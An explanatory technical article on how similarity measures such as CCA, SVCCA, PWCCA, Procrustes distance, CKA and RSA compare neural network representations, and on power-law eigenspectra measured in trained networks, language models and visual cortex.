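# Power-law spectra in neural network activations and what similarity measures such as CKA and SVCCA can detect

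## Activations, eigenspectra and the measures that compare them

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for every input. A layer's representation of an input is the list of its units' activations. Researchers compare representations to find out whether networks that started from different random weights end up representing their data in the same way, how layers within one network differ, or how closely an artificial network resembles a brain. The comparison usually produces a single score, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. Several formulas are in common use, and they can produce very different scores for the same two networks.

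Suppose we compare a two-unit layer from network A with one from network B, and both networks see the same four photographs: a dog by day, a dog at night, a truck by day and a truck at night. In A, the first unit's activations are 8, 8, 2, 2 and the second unit's are 3, 1, 3, 1. In B, they are 6, 6, 4, 4 and 5, −1, 5, −1. Both layers separate dogs from trucks and day from night, but the gap between dogs and trucks is three times the gap between day and night in A, and a third of it in B. The layers are therefore alike to someone who only wants to know which distinctions are present, but not to someone who wants to know which photographs lie close together.

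Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and their numbering is arbitrary. Unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, so subtracting one table of activations from the other doesn't meaningfully compare them. Every measure below avoids this problem.

### The activation matrix and its spectrum

The raw material is the activation matrix $X$, with $n$ rows, one for each input, and $p$ columns, one for each unit. (Many papers use the transpose.) Centering means subtracting each column's mean, so that what remains is how a unit's activation varies from input to input. From here on $X$ and $Y$ are the centered matrices of the two networks. For network A, centering gives

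$$X=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\3&-1\\-3&1\\-3&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

and for B it gives the same pattern of signs with the 3s and 1s exchanged.

Two tables follow from $X$. The covariance matrix, $X^TX/n$, is $p$ by $p$ and records how units vary together. For A it has 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Gram matrix, $XX^T$, is $n$ by $n$ and holds the inner product between the layer's responses to each pair of inputs:

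$$XX^T=\begin{pmatrix}10&8&-8&-10\\8&10&-10&-8\\-8&-10&10&8\\-10&-8&8&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 8 in the first row means that A's responses to the two dog photographs point in nearly the same direction. In B's Gram matrix, the entry for that pair is −8, and the entry for the two daytime photographs is 8.

The singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix as $X=USV^T$, connects the two tables. $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length one, and $S$ is diagonal. The columns of $V$ are the principal components. The first is the direction in activation space along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all those before it. Each column of $U$ is the pattern over inputs that goes with one component. The diagonal entries of $S$ are the singular values, and their squares are the nonzero eigenvalues of both $X^TX$, the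 table over units, and $XX^T$, the table over inputs, so the two tables share one spectrum.

The eigenspectrum is that spectrum divided by $n$ and listed in descending order as $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one principal component. Network A has singular values 6 and 2, so its eigenvalues are 36/4 = 9 and 4/4 = 1, and its first component carries 90 percent of the variance. Network B has the same eigenspectrum, but its first component is the difference between day and night, which is the second component in A.

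A common one-number summary of an eigenspectrum is the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals $k$ when $k$ components share the variance equally and the rest have none, so people read it as an effective number of dimensions. For A it is $10^2/82$, or about 1.2, although the layer has two units.

An eigenspectrum follows a power law when $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$. Then $\log\lambda_i=\text{constant}-\alpha\log i$, so a log-log plot of eigenvalue against rank is a straight line of slope $-\alpha$. The spectra of trained layers often come close to this form over part of their range. A larger exponent concentrates the variance in fewer components. In a layer with 1,000 components, the first ten carry 39 percent of the variance at $\alpha=1$ and the participation ratio is about 34. At $\alpha=2$, the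 first ten carry 94 percent and the participation ratio is about 2.5. Singular values are square roots of eigenvalues (up to the factor $n$), so their exponent is half as large, and mistaking one exponent for the other gives an error of a factor of two.

### Measures that line up directions

*Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) divides the measures into two groups. Measures in the first group fit a map that aligns one network's activation space with the other's, while those in the second compare tables with an entry for each pair of inputs, without needing a map.

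The oldest member of the first camp is canonical correlation analysis, CCA, which the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1936. It looks for a weighted sum of the units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs:

$$\rho_1=\max_{w,\,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw,\,Yv).$$

It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on until no independent directions remain in the narrower layer. The score is the mean of the $\rho_i$ or the mean of their squares. Two layers get a high CCA score if weighted sums of their units can produce the same patterns across inputs, even if those patterns account for very little of the variance in the activations.

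The reason faintness drops out is visible in how the computation runs. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, write the canonical correlations as the singular values of

$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2},$$

where $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ are the covariance matrices of the two layers and $\Sigma_{XY}$ is the table of covariances between them. Multiplying by the inverse square roots rescales each layer until every direction has variance one. Whatever was large or small in the original activations is the same size by the time the comparison happens.

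CCA reached the comparison of deep networks through Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, who put a step in front of it. Singular vector CCA first keeps only the leading components of each layer, enough to reach a set share of the variance (they used 99 percent), and then takes the mean canonical correlation of what is left:

$$\mathrm{SVCCA}=\frac{1}{\min(k_X,k_Y)}\sum_i\rho_i,$$

with $k_X$ and $k_Y$ the numbers of components kept. It counts two layers as similar if their leading components span the same patterns. The argument for the extra step is a thought experiment. Layer $\mathcal A$ has 50 dimensions. Layers $\mathcal B$ and $\mathcal C$ have 200 each, and 50 of those match $\mathcal A$ perfectly in both cases. The other 150 are noise in $\mathcal B$ and useful new directions in $\mathcal C$. Plain CCA returns the same list for both comparisons, fifty ones and then zeros.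 Cutting off the low-variance directions first would tell the two cases apart, provided that the noise is what has low variance. That proviso is an empirical claim about networks, and a good deal hangs on it.

*SVCCA* also defines its cutoff in two different ways. The main text uses 99 percent of the variance, but the formula in the appendix sums the singular values without squaring them. For the 1,000-component layer with $\alpha=2$, the first definition keeps 57 components, and the second, also at 99 percent, keeps about 930. Two people who both report "SVCCA at 99 percent" could therefore have measured quite different things.

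Morcos and colleagues would be hard to accuse of neglecting this family, since one of them, Maithra Raghu, had led the work on SVCCA. Their 2018 complaint was that a plain mean treats every canonical direction as equally important. Projection-weighted CCA, PWCCA, replaces it with a weighted mean,

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i a_i\rho_i}{\sum_i a_i},\qquad a_i=\sum_j\left|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\right|,$$

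where $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$ (one unit's activations) and $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical pattern in the first network, scaled to length one. Two layers count as similar if the patterns that account for most of the first layer's activity also occur in the second. The weights come from one network only, so swapping the two networks can change the score. On synthetic data with a shared signal and unshared noise, Morcos and colleagues found that the plain mean increasingly understated the shared part as the noise took up more dimensions. PWCCA hardly moved, and SVCCA fell in between.

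Procrustes distance allows a much narrower class of maps. It permits only rotations and reflections of the activation space, and asks how much mismatch is left after the best one:

$$d^2=\min_{Q^TQ=I}\|X-YQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^TY\|_*.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of singular values. Expanding the square gives the right-hand side. Only the cross term depends on $Q$, and the best $Q$ aligns the singular vectors of $X^TY$, which leaves the sum of its singular values. Two layers count as similar if a rotation or reflection brings one layer's points close to the other's. If the networks differ in width, the narrower matrix can be padded with columns of zeros so that the formula applies.

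Researchers had already used this old method to align word embeddings across languages, but few early studies comparing layers used it. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, reintroduced it as a serious alternative to CCA and related measures. They first divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm, which removes the overall scale of the activations and keeps $d^2$ between 0 and 2.

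### Measures that compare pairs of inputs

The second camp starts from the Gram matrix. Its rows and columns are inputs, and both networks saw the same inputs, so the two tables already line up entry by entry. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment, CKA, to the study of networks on this basis. Linear CKA treats each Gram matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists:

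$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(XX^TYY^T)}{\|XX^T\|_F\,\|YY^T\|_F}=\frac{\|X^TY\|_F^2}{\|X^TX\|_F\,\|Y^TY\|_F}.$$

Linear CKA counts two layers as similar if the pairs of inputs with large inner products in one layer also have large inner products, of the same sign, in the other. The same score can be computed from the sum of the squared inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. Statisticians have known the linear version as the RV coefficient since the 1970s, and the kernel version came from machine learning in the early 2000s. The kernel version can replace the inner product with another measure of similarity between responses. Kornblith and his co-authors tried one such kernel, got similar results in most of their experiments, and used the linear form by default.

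CKA is still a standard tool, but it has no unbiased estimator. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, therefore derive error bounds for a distance built from the same inner product as CKA.

Normalized Bures similarity, NBS, looks much like CKA on paper. Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, borrowed it from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at least cost. For linear Gram matrices it reduces to

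$$\mathrm{NBS}=\frac{\|X^TY\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}.$$

The numerator of NBS sums the singular values of $X^TY$, whereas CKA sums their squares. The same sum appears in the Procrustes distance. Harvey and colleagues proved that NBS is exactly the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, the smallest angle between $X$ and any rotated or reflected copy of $Y$. NBS therefore measures the same similarity as the Procrustes distance, except that it ignores overall scale. The theorem also means that the arccosine of NBS obeys the triangle inequality, so it behaves as a true distance among three or more networks. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026) uses this angular form.

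Neuroscientists had been comparing tables of this kind for a decade before CKA. Representational similarity analysis, RSA, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in 2008, computes the distance between a system's responses to every pair of inputs, does the same for the second system, and correlates the two lists of distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{vec}(D^X),\,\mathrm{vec}(D^Y)\big),$$

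where $\mathrm{vec}$ lists the entries on one side of the diagonal. Systems count as similar if they place the same pairs of inputs near together and the same pairs far apart. RSA is really a family of measures. The distance may be Euclidean or something else, and the comparison may be a Pearson correlation, a rank correlation or a cosine.

One member of the family is CKA under another name. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that the two approaches largely coincide once RSA includes a centering step. The exact statement concerns squared Euclidean distances and a cosine comparison, and the algebra is short. With $K$ for the Gram matrix, the squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ is

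$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}.$$

Centering the rows and columns of $D$ removes the first term, which is constant along each row, and the second, which is constant down each column. This leaves $-2$ times the centered Gram matrix, and the factor of $-2$ cancels in the cosine between two such matrices.

Without the centering, the scores differ. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, gives an example with three inputs and two units in which linear CKA is 0 and the uncentered cosine is about 1/3, the lowest possible for three points in the plane. Distances are never negative, so the uncentered cosine between two lists of them is always positive.

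These seven measures are a small selection. Harvey and her co-authors cite a survey that lists more than thirty, including some that depend only on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbors.

### What a measure leaves out

The measures differ most clearly in which of three kinds of change to a layer leave the score unchanged. Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by the same number. An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the activation space, and reordering the units is a special case. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as it collapses none of them to zero.

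Few people dispute the first two invariances, but Raghu and colleagues and Kornblith and colleagues disagree about invariance to all invertible linear maps. The argument for it is that a change to the activations shouldn't affect the similarity score if it makes no difference to what the network computes. The next layer usually begins by multiplying the activations $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, so replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

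The 2019 paper argues that stretching affects how a network learns, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes faster progress along directions of high variance. The relative size of directions is also fairly consistent between networks trained from different starting points, which suggests that it carries information. A measure that is unaffected by rotations and by separate rescaling of each unit must also be unaffected by every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation in succession.

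Let $X$ and $Y$ be two $n\times p$ matrices of rank $n$, which requires at least as many units as inputs. Then any measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument gives $X$ and $Y$ the same score against every third representation $Z$. The proof adds $p-n$ rows to $X$ to make a square invertible matrix $X'$, does the same to $Y$ to make $Y'$, and sets $A=X'^{-1}Y'$. Since $A$ is invertible and $XA=Y$, the two scores must be equal. Geometrically, an invertible linear map can carry any $n$ linearly independent points onto any other $n$ linearly independent points in the same space.

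Centering removes one dimension, so in practice the problem starts at $n-1$ units. If networks A and B each had three units with linearly independent activations on the four photographs, every canonical correlation between them would be 1, whatever the activations were. Having this many units is not unusual. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 65,536 units if each position counts separately, which is more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the dataset of small images used in many of these studies. The theorem does not apply to measures that are invariant only to rotations and scaling, although they have other problems when there are few inputs.

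The table sets the invariances beside the scores for the two small networks. All the measures in it are unaffected by isotropic scaling.

| Measure | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by any invertible linear map | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean) | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | yes | only if the cut keeps the same subspace | 1.00 |
| SVCCA, keeping 90% of variance | yes | only if the cut keeps the same subspace | 0.00 |
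| PWCCA | no | no | 1.00 |
| NBS (cosine of angular Procrustes distance) | yes | no | 0.60 |
| Linear CKA, or centered RSA | yes | no | 0.22 |
| RSA, squared distances, rank correlation | yes | no | 0.50 |
| RSA, squared distances, Pearson correlation | yes | no | −0.32 |

PWCCA fails even the rotation test because its weights sum absolute values over individual units, and rotation changes the units. The two SVCCA rows use the same activations but different variance thresholds. At 99 percent, SVCCA keeps both components in each network, and their spans match perfectly. At 90 percent, it keeps only the difference between dogs and trucks in A and only the difference between day and night in B, so the remaining subspaces have nothing in common.

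All of these scores are correct. They differ because network B is network A with one unit shrunk to a third and the other tripled, and the formulas weight this rescaling differently. Ding and colleagues note that CKA and the CCA family also lead to conflicting conclusions about whether real networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. The example had only two directions, with variances in a ratio of nine to one, so it was easy to see which of them each score reflected. This is harder in a trained layer, which may have a thousand directions, with a few carrying most of the variance and a long tail sharing the rest.

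## Eigenspectra measured in trained networks and in cortex

Interest in that long tail began with *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), by Carsen Stringer and colleagues. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice, where visual signals first reach the cortex, while the mice looked at natural scenes. The variance along the principal components followed a power law with an exponent close to 1. Kong, Margalit and colleagues then looked for the same decay in monkeys and artificial networks in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022).

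When the exponent is 1, components 11 to 100 together account for about as much variance as components 101 to 1,000, and so does each further tenfold range, so the tail as a whole never becomes negligible. Each tenfold range accounts for less variance than the one before it if the exponent is larger than 1, and more if it is smaller.

### Recordings from cortex

A neuron doesn't respond in quite the same way when the same picture appears twice. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) counts this noise as variance, and because noise spreads over many directions it can swamp the lower components. Stringer and colleagues therefore developed cross-validated PCA, or cvPCA, which needs at least two presentations of every picture. Write $X^{(1)}$ and $X^{(2)}$ for the two sets of responses. The method computes the principal components $v_j$ from $X^{(1)}$ alone, projects both sets onto them,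 and multiplies the projections picture by picture:

$$\hat\lambda_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(X^{(1)}v_j\big)_i\big(X^{(2)}v_j\big)_i.$$

The part of the response that depends on the picture is the same in both presentations, so it contributes its full variance. The noise differs between presentations, and its products average to zero. For a direction with a signal variance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, ordinary PCA gives about 1.1 and cvPCA about 0.1. Artificial networks produce the same activations each time a picture is presented, so the network studies below use ordinary PCA.

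Kong and colleagues applied cvPCA to existing recordings of 166 V1 neurons in two macaques. The monkeys had seen natural scenes and synthetic images, but the eigenspectrum comes only from responses to the natural scenes. The exponent was a little above 1 and stayed there when the analysis used only some of these scenes. Recordings of 166 neurons give at most 166 components, which span barely two powers of ten, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent may not have converged.

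The human data cover a much wider range. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) uses functional MRI recordings of eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs several times. MRI tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, so the columns of $X$ are 12,000 to 18,000 voxels instead of neurons. The method, cross-decomposition, uses seven eighths of the images to find matching directions in two sets of responses, then measures the shared variance on the remaining eighth. The two sets can come from one person on two occasions or from two people. Within a person, the spectrum followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.6 over nearly four powers of ten in rank. Between people, on the 766 images that all eight had seen at least twice, the exponent was about 1.5 over two powers of ten.

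The steeper slope reported for human cortex doesn't show that its spectrum is steeper than that of mouse cortex, because the two were measured with different methods. Cross-decomposition, used for the human data, counts only variance that generalizes to new images, while cvPCA, used for the mouse data, counts any variance that recurs when the same image is repeated. Gauthaman and colleagues show that ordinary PCA, cvPCA and cross-decomposition give three different slopes on the same subject, and they warn against comparing the exponents. They also found a similar slope, at about a tenth of the amplitude, in a frontal region that responds only weakly to pictures. They take this as a hint that the pattern extends beyond vision. The finding also makes the slope weaker evidence about what visual cortex in particular is doing.

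### Networks trained on images

The first network measurements gave much lower exponents, well below 1. Kong and colleagues studied ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filters at every position in an image) trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. They computed each layer's eigenspectrum on 2,816 photographs and fitted a line through ranks 10 to 999. The exponents were still lower than the macaque ones when they limited the networks to 166 randomly chosen units to match the macaque data.

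They had expected the exponent to correlate with robustness, for reasons explained below. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images slightly altered to fool it, raised the exponent in both architectures, though not to 1. Across 40 models, however, the correlation between the exponent and accuracy on such images was only 0.36. It fell to 0.16, no longer statistically significant, when they changed the regression method used to choose the layer representing each model.

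*Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) measured exponents in three sizes each of VGG (an older convolutional design), ResNet and the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. All nine networks had been trained on ImageNet, and the test images came from STL-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object. Most intermediate layers had exponents below 1 in the convolutional networks and above 1 in the transformers. The deepest layers of all nine had exponents near 1. For the transformers, the paper used only the activations of a single summary token, so the two families differ in what went into $X$ as well as in design.

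The exponent depended less on the training objective than on depth. Ghosh and his co-authors compared a ResNet-50 trained on labels with three trained by self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled images, mostly by giving altered copies of the same image similar representations. In all four networks, the exponent was closer to 1 in the deeper layers than in the middle ones.

Their main claim was that layers with exponents near 1 are the most useful for new tasks. They trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on each layer's activations and compared its accuracy with the layer's exponent. On STL-10, the correlation was −0.922 among layers with exponents above 1, so accuracy rose as the exponent fell towards 1. For layers with exponents below 1, the paper gives two values. The main text repeats −0.922, which would mean that accuracy fell as the exponent rose towards 1,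 the opposite of the claim. The figure caption gives 0.493, which has the right sign but is much weaker. On MIT67, a set of indoor scenes, the correlations were −0.667 above 1 and 0.708 below 1, with label-trained ResNets as exceptions.

In *α-ReQ*, the same group (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues) proposed using the exponent to choose among self-supervised models without labels. They found that it tracked accuracy across a wide range of settings for one self-supervised method, Barlow Twins. They are more guarded about the power law itself, writing that the spectra "loosely conform" to one, and they call an exponent near 1 necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Shuffling the rows of $X$, so that each photograph gets some other photograph's activations, leaves the eigenspectrum unchanged, but a linear probe can no longer find the labels.

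The most careful layer-by-layer figures come from Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*. They ran all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images through three small networks: a four-layer fully connected network, a VGG-style convolutional network and a ResNet-20. No layer had more than 16,384 units, so there were always more images than dimensions. They fitted every exponent over ranks 11 to 200. The exponent for the raw images was 1.35. In the trained networks, the flattest intermediate layers had exponents of 0.89, 0.56 and 0.33 respectively, and the last layers had 1.53, 1.46 and 1.40. Ghosh and colleagues also saw a dip in the middle layers and a rise at the end in convolutional networks. Their last-layer exponents were different, but they used different images and networks, and probably fitted different ranks.

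### Language models

In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) studied feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token of text separately. They trained LLaMA-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters, each at eight feed-forward widths. They report a typical exponent of about 1.1 to 1.3 but do not describe how they fitted it.

The paper also reports a "sharp transition" near an exponent of 1.2. It claims that at least half the components are needed to reach 80 percent of the variance below that value, and fewer than a tenth above it. This claim rests on synthetic spectra that follow exact power laws, and the paper's table shows a gradual change. With 2,048 components, the leading tenth carries 54 percent of the variance at an exponent of 0.8, 72 percent at 1.0, 86 percent at 1.2 and 96 percent at 1.5. At 1.0, a quarter of the components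 already carries 83 percent, so fewer than half are needed. The only thing that distinguishes 1.2 is that the leading tenth passes the 80 percent mark slightly below it.

Besides the participation ratio, they report a "soft rank", the exponential of the entropy of the normalized eigenvalues. Like the participation ratio, it equals $k$ when $k$ components share the variance equally, but it responds more to the tail. In their measured data, soft rank grew almost in proportion to the layer's width, with fitted exponents between 0.87 and 1.07. The participation ratio grew more slowly and much less regularly, with exponents between 0.41 and 0.60, so widening a layer mostly added directions with little variance.

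In the 130-million-parameter model with a feed-forward width of 2,048, the participation ratio was 32 and the soft rank 525. An exact power law with 2,048 components would need an exponent of about 1.04 to match the participation ratio and about 0.88 to match the soft rank. Exponents of 1.1 to 1.3 would give a soft rank of at most 160. So these layers can't all follow a single power law from the first component to the last. Compared with any one power law, either the leading components hold too much of the variance or the later ones decay too slowly.

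Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, avoid this problem by fitting only a stated part of the tail. They used ranks 100 to 200 for 12-layer language models, 200 to 400 for 36-layer models and 400 to 800 for 48-layer models of up to 3.57 billion parameters. They chose higher ranks for larger models because they expected those models to have learned more directions, which should leave the unlearned tail at higher ranks. The exponents they plot from early in training range from roughly 0.6 to 1.0.

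They then trained the same architecture with different batch sizes (the amount of text the model processes before each weight update). Models trained with different batch sizes had clearly different eigenspectra even at the same loss, and changing the random seed had a much smaller effect. Models with a flatter tail early in training also tended to need less text to reach the target loss. The average rank correlation within an architecture was 0.97 for the 12-layer models and 0.95 for the larger ones. But these correlations rest on few points. The 36-layer comparisons used at most four batch sizes, and four points have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into perfect order at random. The correlation was strongest in the deepest layer they stored, and weak or inconsistent in sign in early and middle layers.

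The exponent can also rise and fall within a single training run. Liu and his co-authors saw phases of collapse, expansion and compression in some small-batch runs, but they treat this as secondary evidence because the pattern depended on how they aligned the measurements. They cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, *Tracing the representation geometry of language models from pretraining to post-training*, for similar back-and-forth changes that are not visible in the loss, which falls steadily.

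The table collects the exponents.

| System | Inputs | Ranks fitted | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1, about 10,000 neurons (Stringer and colleagues) | natural scenes | cvPCA | about 1 |
| Macaque V1, 166 neurons (Kong and colleagues) | natural scenes | cvPCA | slightly above 1 |
| Human visual cortex (Gauthaman and colleagues) | about 10,000 photographs | nearly four powers of ten | about 1.6 |
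| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 (Kong and colleagues) | 2,816 ImageNet photographs | 10–999 | well below 1 |
| VGG and ResNet, middle layers (Ghosh and colleagues) | STL-10 | not stated | mostly below 1 |
| Vision transformers (Ghosh and colleagues) | STL-10 | not stated | mostly above 1, near 1 at the end |
| Three small networks, flattest middle layer (Paquette and colleagues) | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 11–200 | 0.33 to 0.89 |
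| The same networks, last layer (Paquette and colleagues) | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 11–200 | 1.40 to 1.53 |
| LLaMA-type feed-forward layers (Jha and Reagen) | web text | not stated | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Language models of 12 to 48 layers (Liu and colleagues) | web text | 100–200 up to 400–800 | roughly 0.6 to 1.0 |

### Why a spectrum might decay

Stringer and colleagues explained the mouse result by smoothness: similar pictures should produce similar responses. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, work through the simplest case, in which the input is a single angle $\theta$, such as the tilt of a bar. Suppose the components come in pairs, and the $n$-th pair responds as $n^{-\alpha/2}\cos n\theta$ and $n^{-\alpha/2}\sin n\theta$. Each pair then has a variance proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If the bar turns slightly, the $n$-th pair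 changes at a rate of $n$ times its amplitude, so the squared rate of change of the whole population is

$$\sum_n n^2\cdot n^{-\alpha}=\sum_n n^{2-\alpha}.$$

As the population grows, this sum stays finite only if $\alpha>3$. Below that, even a tiny turn of the bar can change the response drastically, and the responses trace out a fractal curve.

An input with $D$ dimensions has more waves at each frequency. The number of waves with frequency up to $k$ grows as $k^D$, so the $n$-th component has a frequency of about $n^{1/D}$, and the condition becomes

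$$\alpha>1+\frac{2}{D}.$$

For photographs, $D$ is very large, so the bound is close to 1. Kong and colleagues therefore expected networks with exponents below 1 to be easy to fool with tiny changes to an image.

The bound rules out slow decay but not fast decay, so it doesn't explain why mouse V1 should sit right next to it. Stringer and colleagues conjectured that the cortex packs in as much detail as smoothness allows. Tatsukawa and Teramae tested part of this idea by calculating the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an ideal decoder could recover the input from noisy responses. For the single angle it is

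$$I=\frac{Z}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2Z},\qquad Z=\sum_n n^{2-\alpha},$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the strength of the noise in the neurons and $\sigma_1$ that of the noise in the input. When $\alpha$ is 3 or less, $Z$ grows without limit and $I$ approaches $1/\sigma_1^2$. A fractal code therefore loses no information, because a decoder can rely on the low-frequency components, which are still intact. Above 3 the information falls as $\alpha$ rises.

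Any exponent up to the critical one is therefore equally good if only information matters. Tatsukawa and Teramae choose among these exponents by subtracting an energy penalty $\gamma\sum_n n^{-\alpha}$, which is proportional to total activity. Slower decay means more activity, so the best choice is the steepest spectrum that loses no information, which is the critical one. The argument holds only if $\gamma$ is small, and for photographs it must be very small, because at the critical exponent the penalty changes at a rate of about $\gamma D^2/4$, while the corresponding rate for the information stays bounded as $D$ grows.

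Both accounts concern populations that grow without limit. In a network with a fixed number of units, all these sums are finite, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, so a layer can have an exponent of 0.6 without contradicting either account. For finite networks, Agrawal and colleagues instead analyze fitting a linear readout to the activations by gradient descent. The readout learns along each component at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so the smallest eigenvalue sets the total training time. With $N$ training examples and a power law, this time grows as $\lambda_1/\lambda_N=N^\alpha$, so larger exponents make training slower. They argue against small exponents by proving an upper bound on the error that depends on the share of variance in the tail. Together, the two results favor a middle range of exponents, but not 1 in particular.

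Paquette and colleagues need no optimization of any kind. They consider one layer with random weights, and ask what happens to inputs whose own covariance has a power-law spectrum. If the layer's activation function is a polynomial of degree $q$, its eigenvalues satisfy

$$\lambda_j\asymp\left(\frac{\log^{q-1}(j+1)}{j}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the exponent of the input and $\asymp$ means equal up to constant factors. Apart from the logarithm, the layer inherits the exponent of its data.

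Squaring shows where the logarithm comes from. The square of a weighted sum of input coordinates contains products of pairs of coordinates. If coordinates $a$ and $b$ have variances $a^{-\alpha}$ and $b^{-\alpha}$, their product has variance about $(ab)^{-\alpha}$. The number of pairs with $ab\le T$ grows as $T\log T$, so the component with variance $T^{-\alpha}$ has rank about $T\log T$. The variance at rank $j$ is therefore about $(\log j/j)^\alpha$. Higher powers add more logarithms because they contain products of more coordinates.

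The theorem assumes Gaussian data, Gaussian weights, $\alpha>1$ and an input with enough dimensions. It covers nearly all the layer's components, and a looser version covers the rest. Simulations with real CIFAR-10 images and with ReLU, the activation function that sets negative values to zero, showed much the same decay. But the logarithm matters in practice. In fits to ranks 11 to 200 for squared and cubed activations, an input exponent of 1.31 gave fitted exponents of only 1.06 to 1.17.

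### What training changes

If random layers already have power-law spectra, then power-law decay alone is not evidence that a network has learned anything. Natural images have such a spectrum even before a network processes them. Training changes the exponent, and Paquette and colleagues measured the size of this change on CIFAR-10 by comparing the same network designs before and after training.

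With random weights, the fully connected ReLU network flattened the spectrum a little at each layer, and the exponent fell from 1.35 in the images to 0.95 after four layers. The exponent ended at 1.05 in the random convolutional network and stayed between 1.13 and 1.34 in the random ResNet-20. Training flattened the spectra of the middle layers much further, to an exponent of 0.33 in the ResNet-20, and made the last layer's spectrum steeper than that of the images. The variance in the middle of a trained network is therefore spread over many more components than the data would suggest, and by the last layer it is concentrated in fewer components again. The leading components in trained networks also contain the average activations of the ten classes, so the fits start at rank 11.

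Inheritance from the input explains the spectra in cortex less completely. Tatsukawa and Teramae describe the exponents in mouse V1 as independent of the input's statistics, whereas the exponent of a layer that merely passed on the spectrum of its data would depend on them. Gauthaman and colleagues applied the analysis from their human study to a bank of Gabor filters, a standard model of how V1 neurons respond to local stripes and edges, and the filters could not fully account for the measured spectra.

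Good performance doesn't determine the exponent either. The matched language models of Liu and colleagues had equal losses but spectra with different tails, and the adversarially trained networks of Kong and colleagues had steeper spectra than ordinary networks of the same design. Conversely, two representations can share every eigenvalue even though only one of them is useful, as Agrawal and colleagues showed with shuffled photographs. Networks A and B in the four-photograph example also had identical eigenspectra. To find out whether two networks have learned the same thing, one has to compare the components themselves.

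### How straight the line is

Most of these studies estimate the exponent by fitting a least-squares line to the logarithm of the eigenvalue against the logarithm of the rank. This gives an exponent whether or not the spectrum is a power law. Paquette and colleagues report that every layer they fitted had an $R^2$, the share of variation that the line accounts for, of at least 0.977. But spectra that don't follow a pure power law can also score highly. Over ranks 11 to 200, a purely exponential decay would score about 0.90. A power law with an exponential cutoff, $\lambda_j\propto j^{-1}e^{-j/300}$, would score above 0.99, even though its local slope steepens from 1.04 to 1.67 over those ranks. Gauthaman and colleagues acknowledge that a lognormal curve or a power law with a cutoff might fit the human data equally well, and that telling them apart would take enormous datasets.

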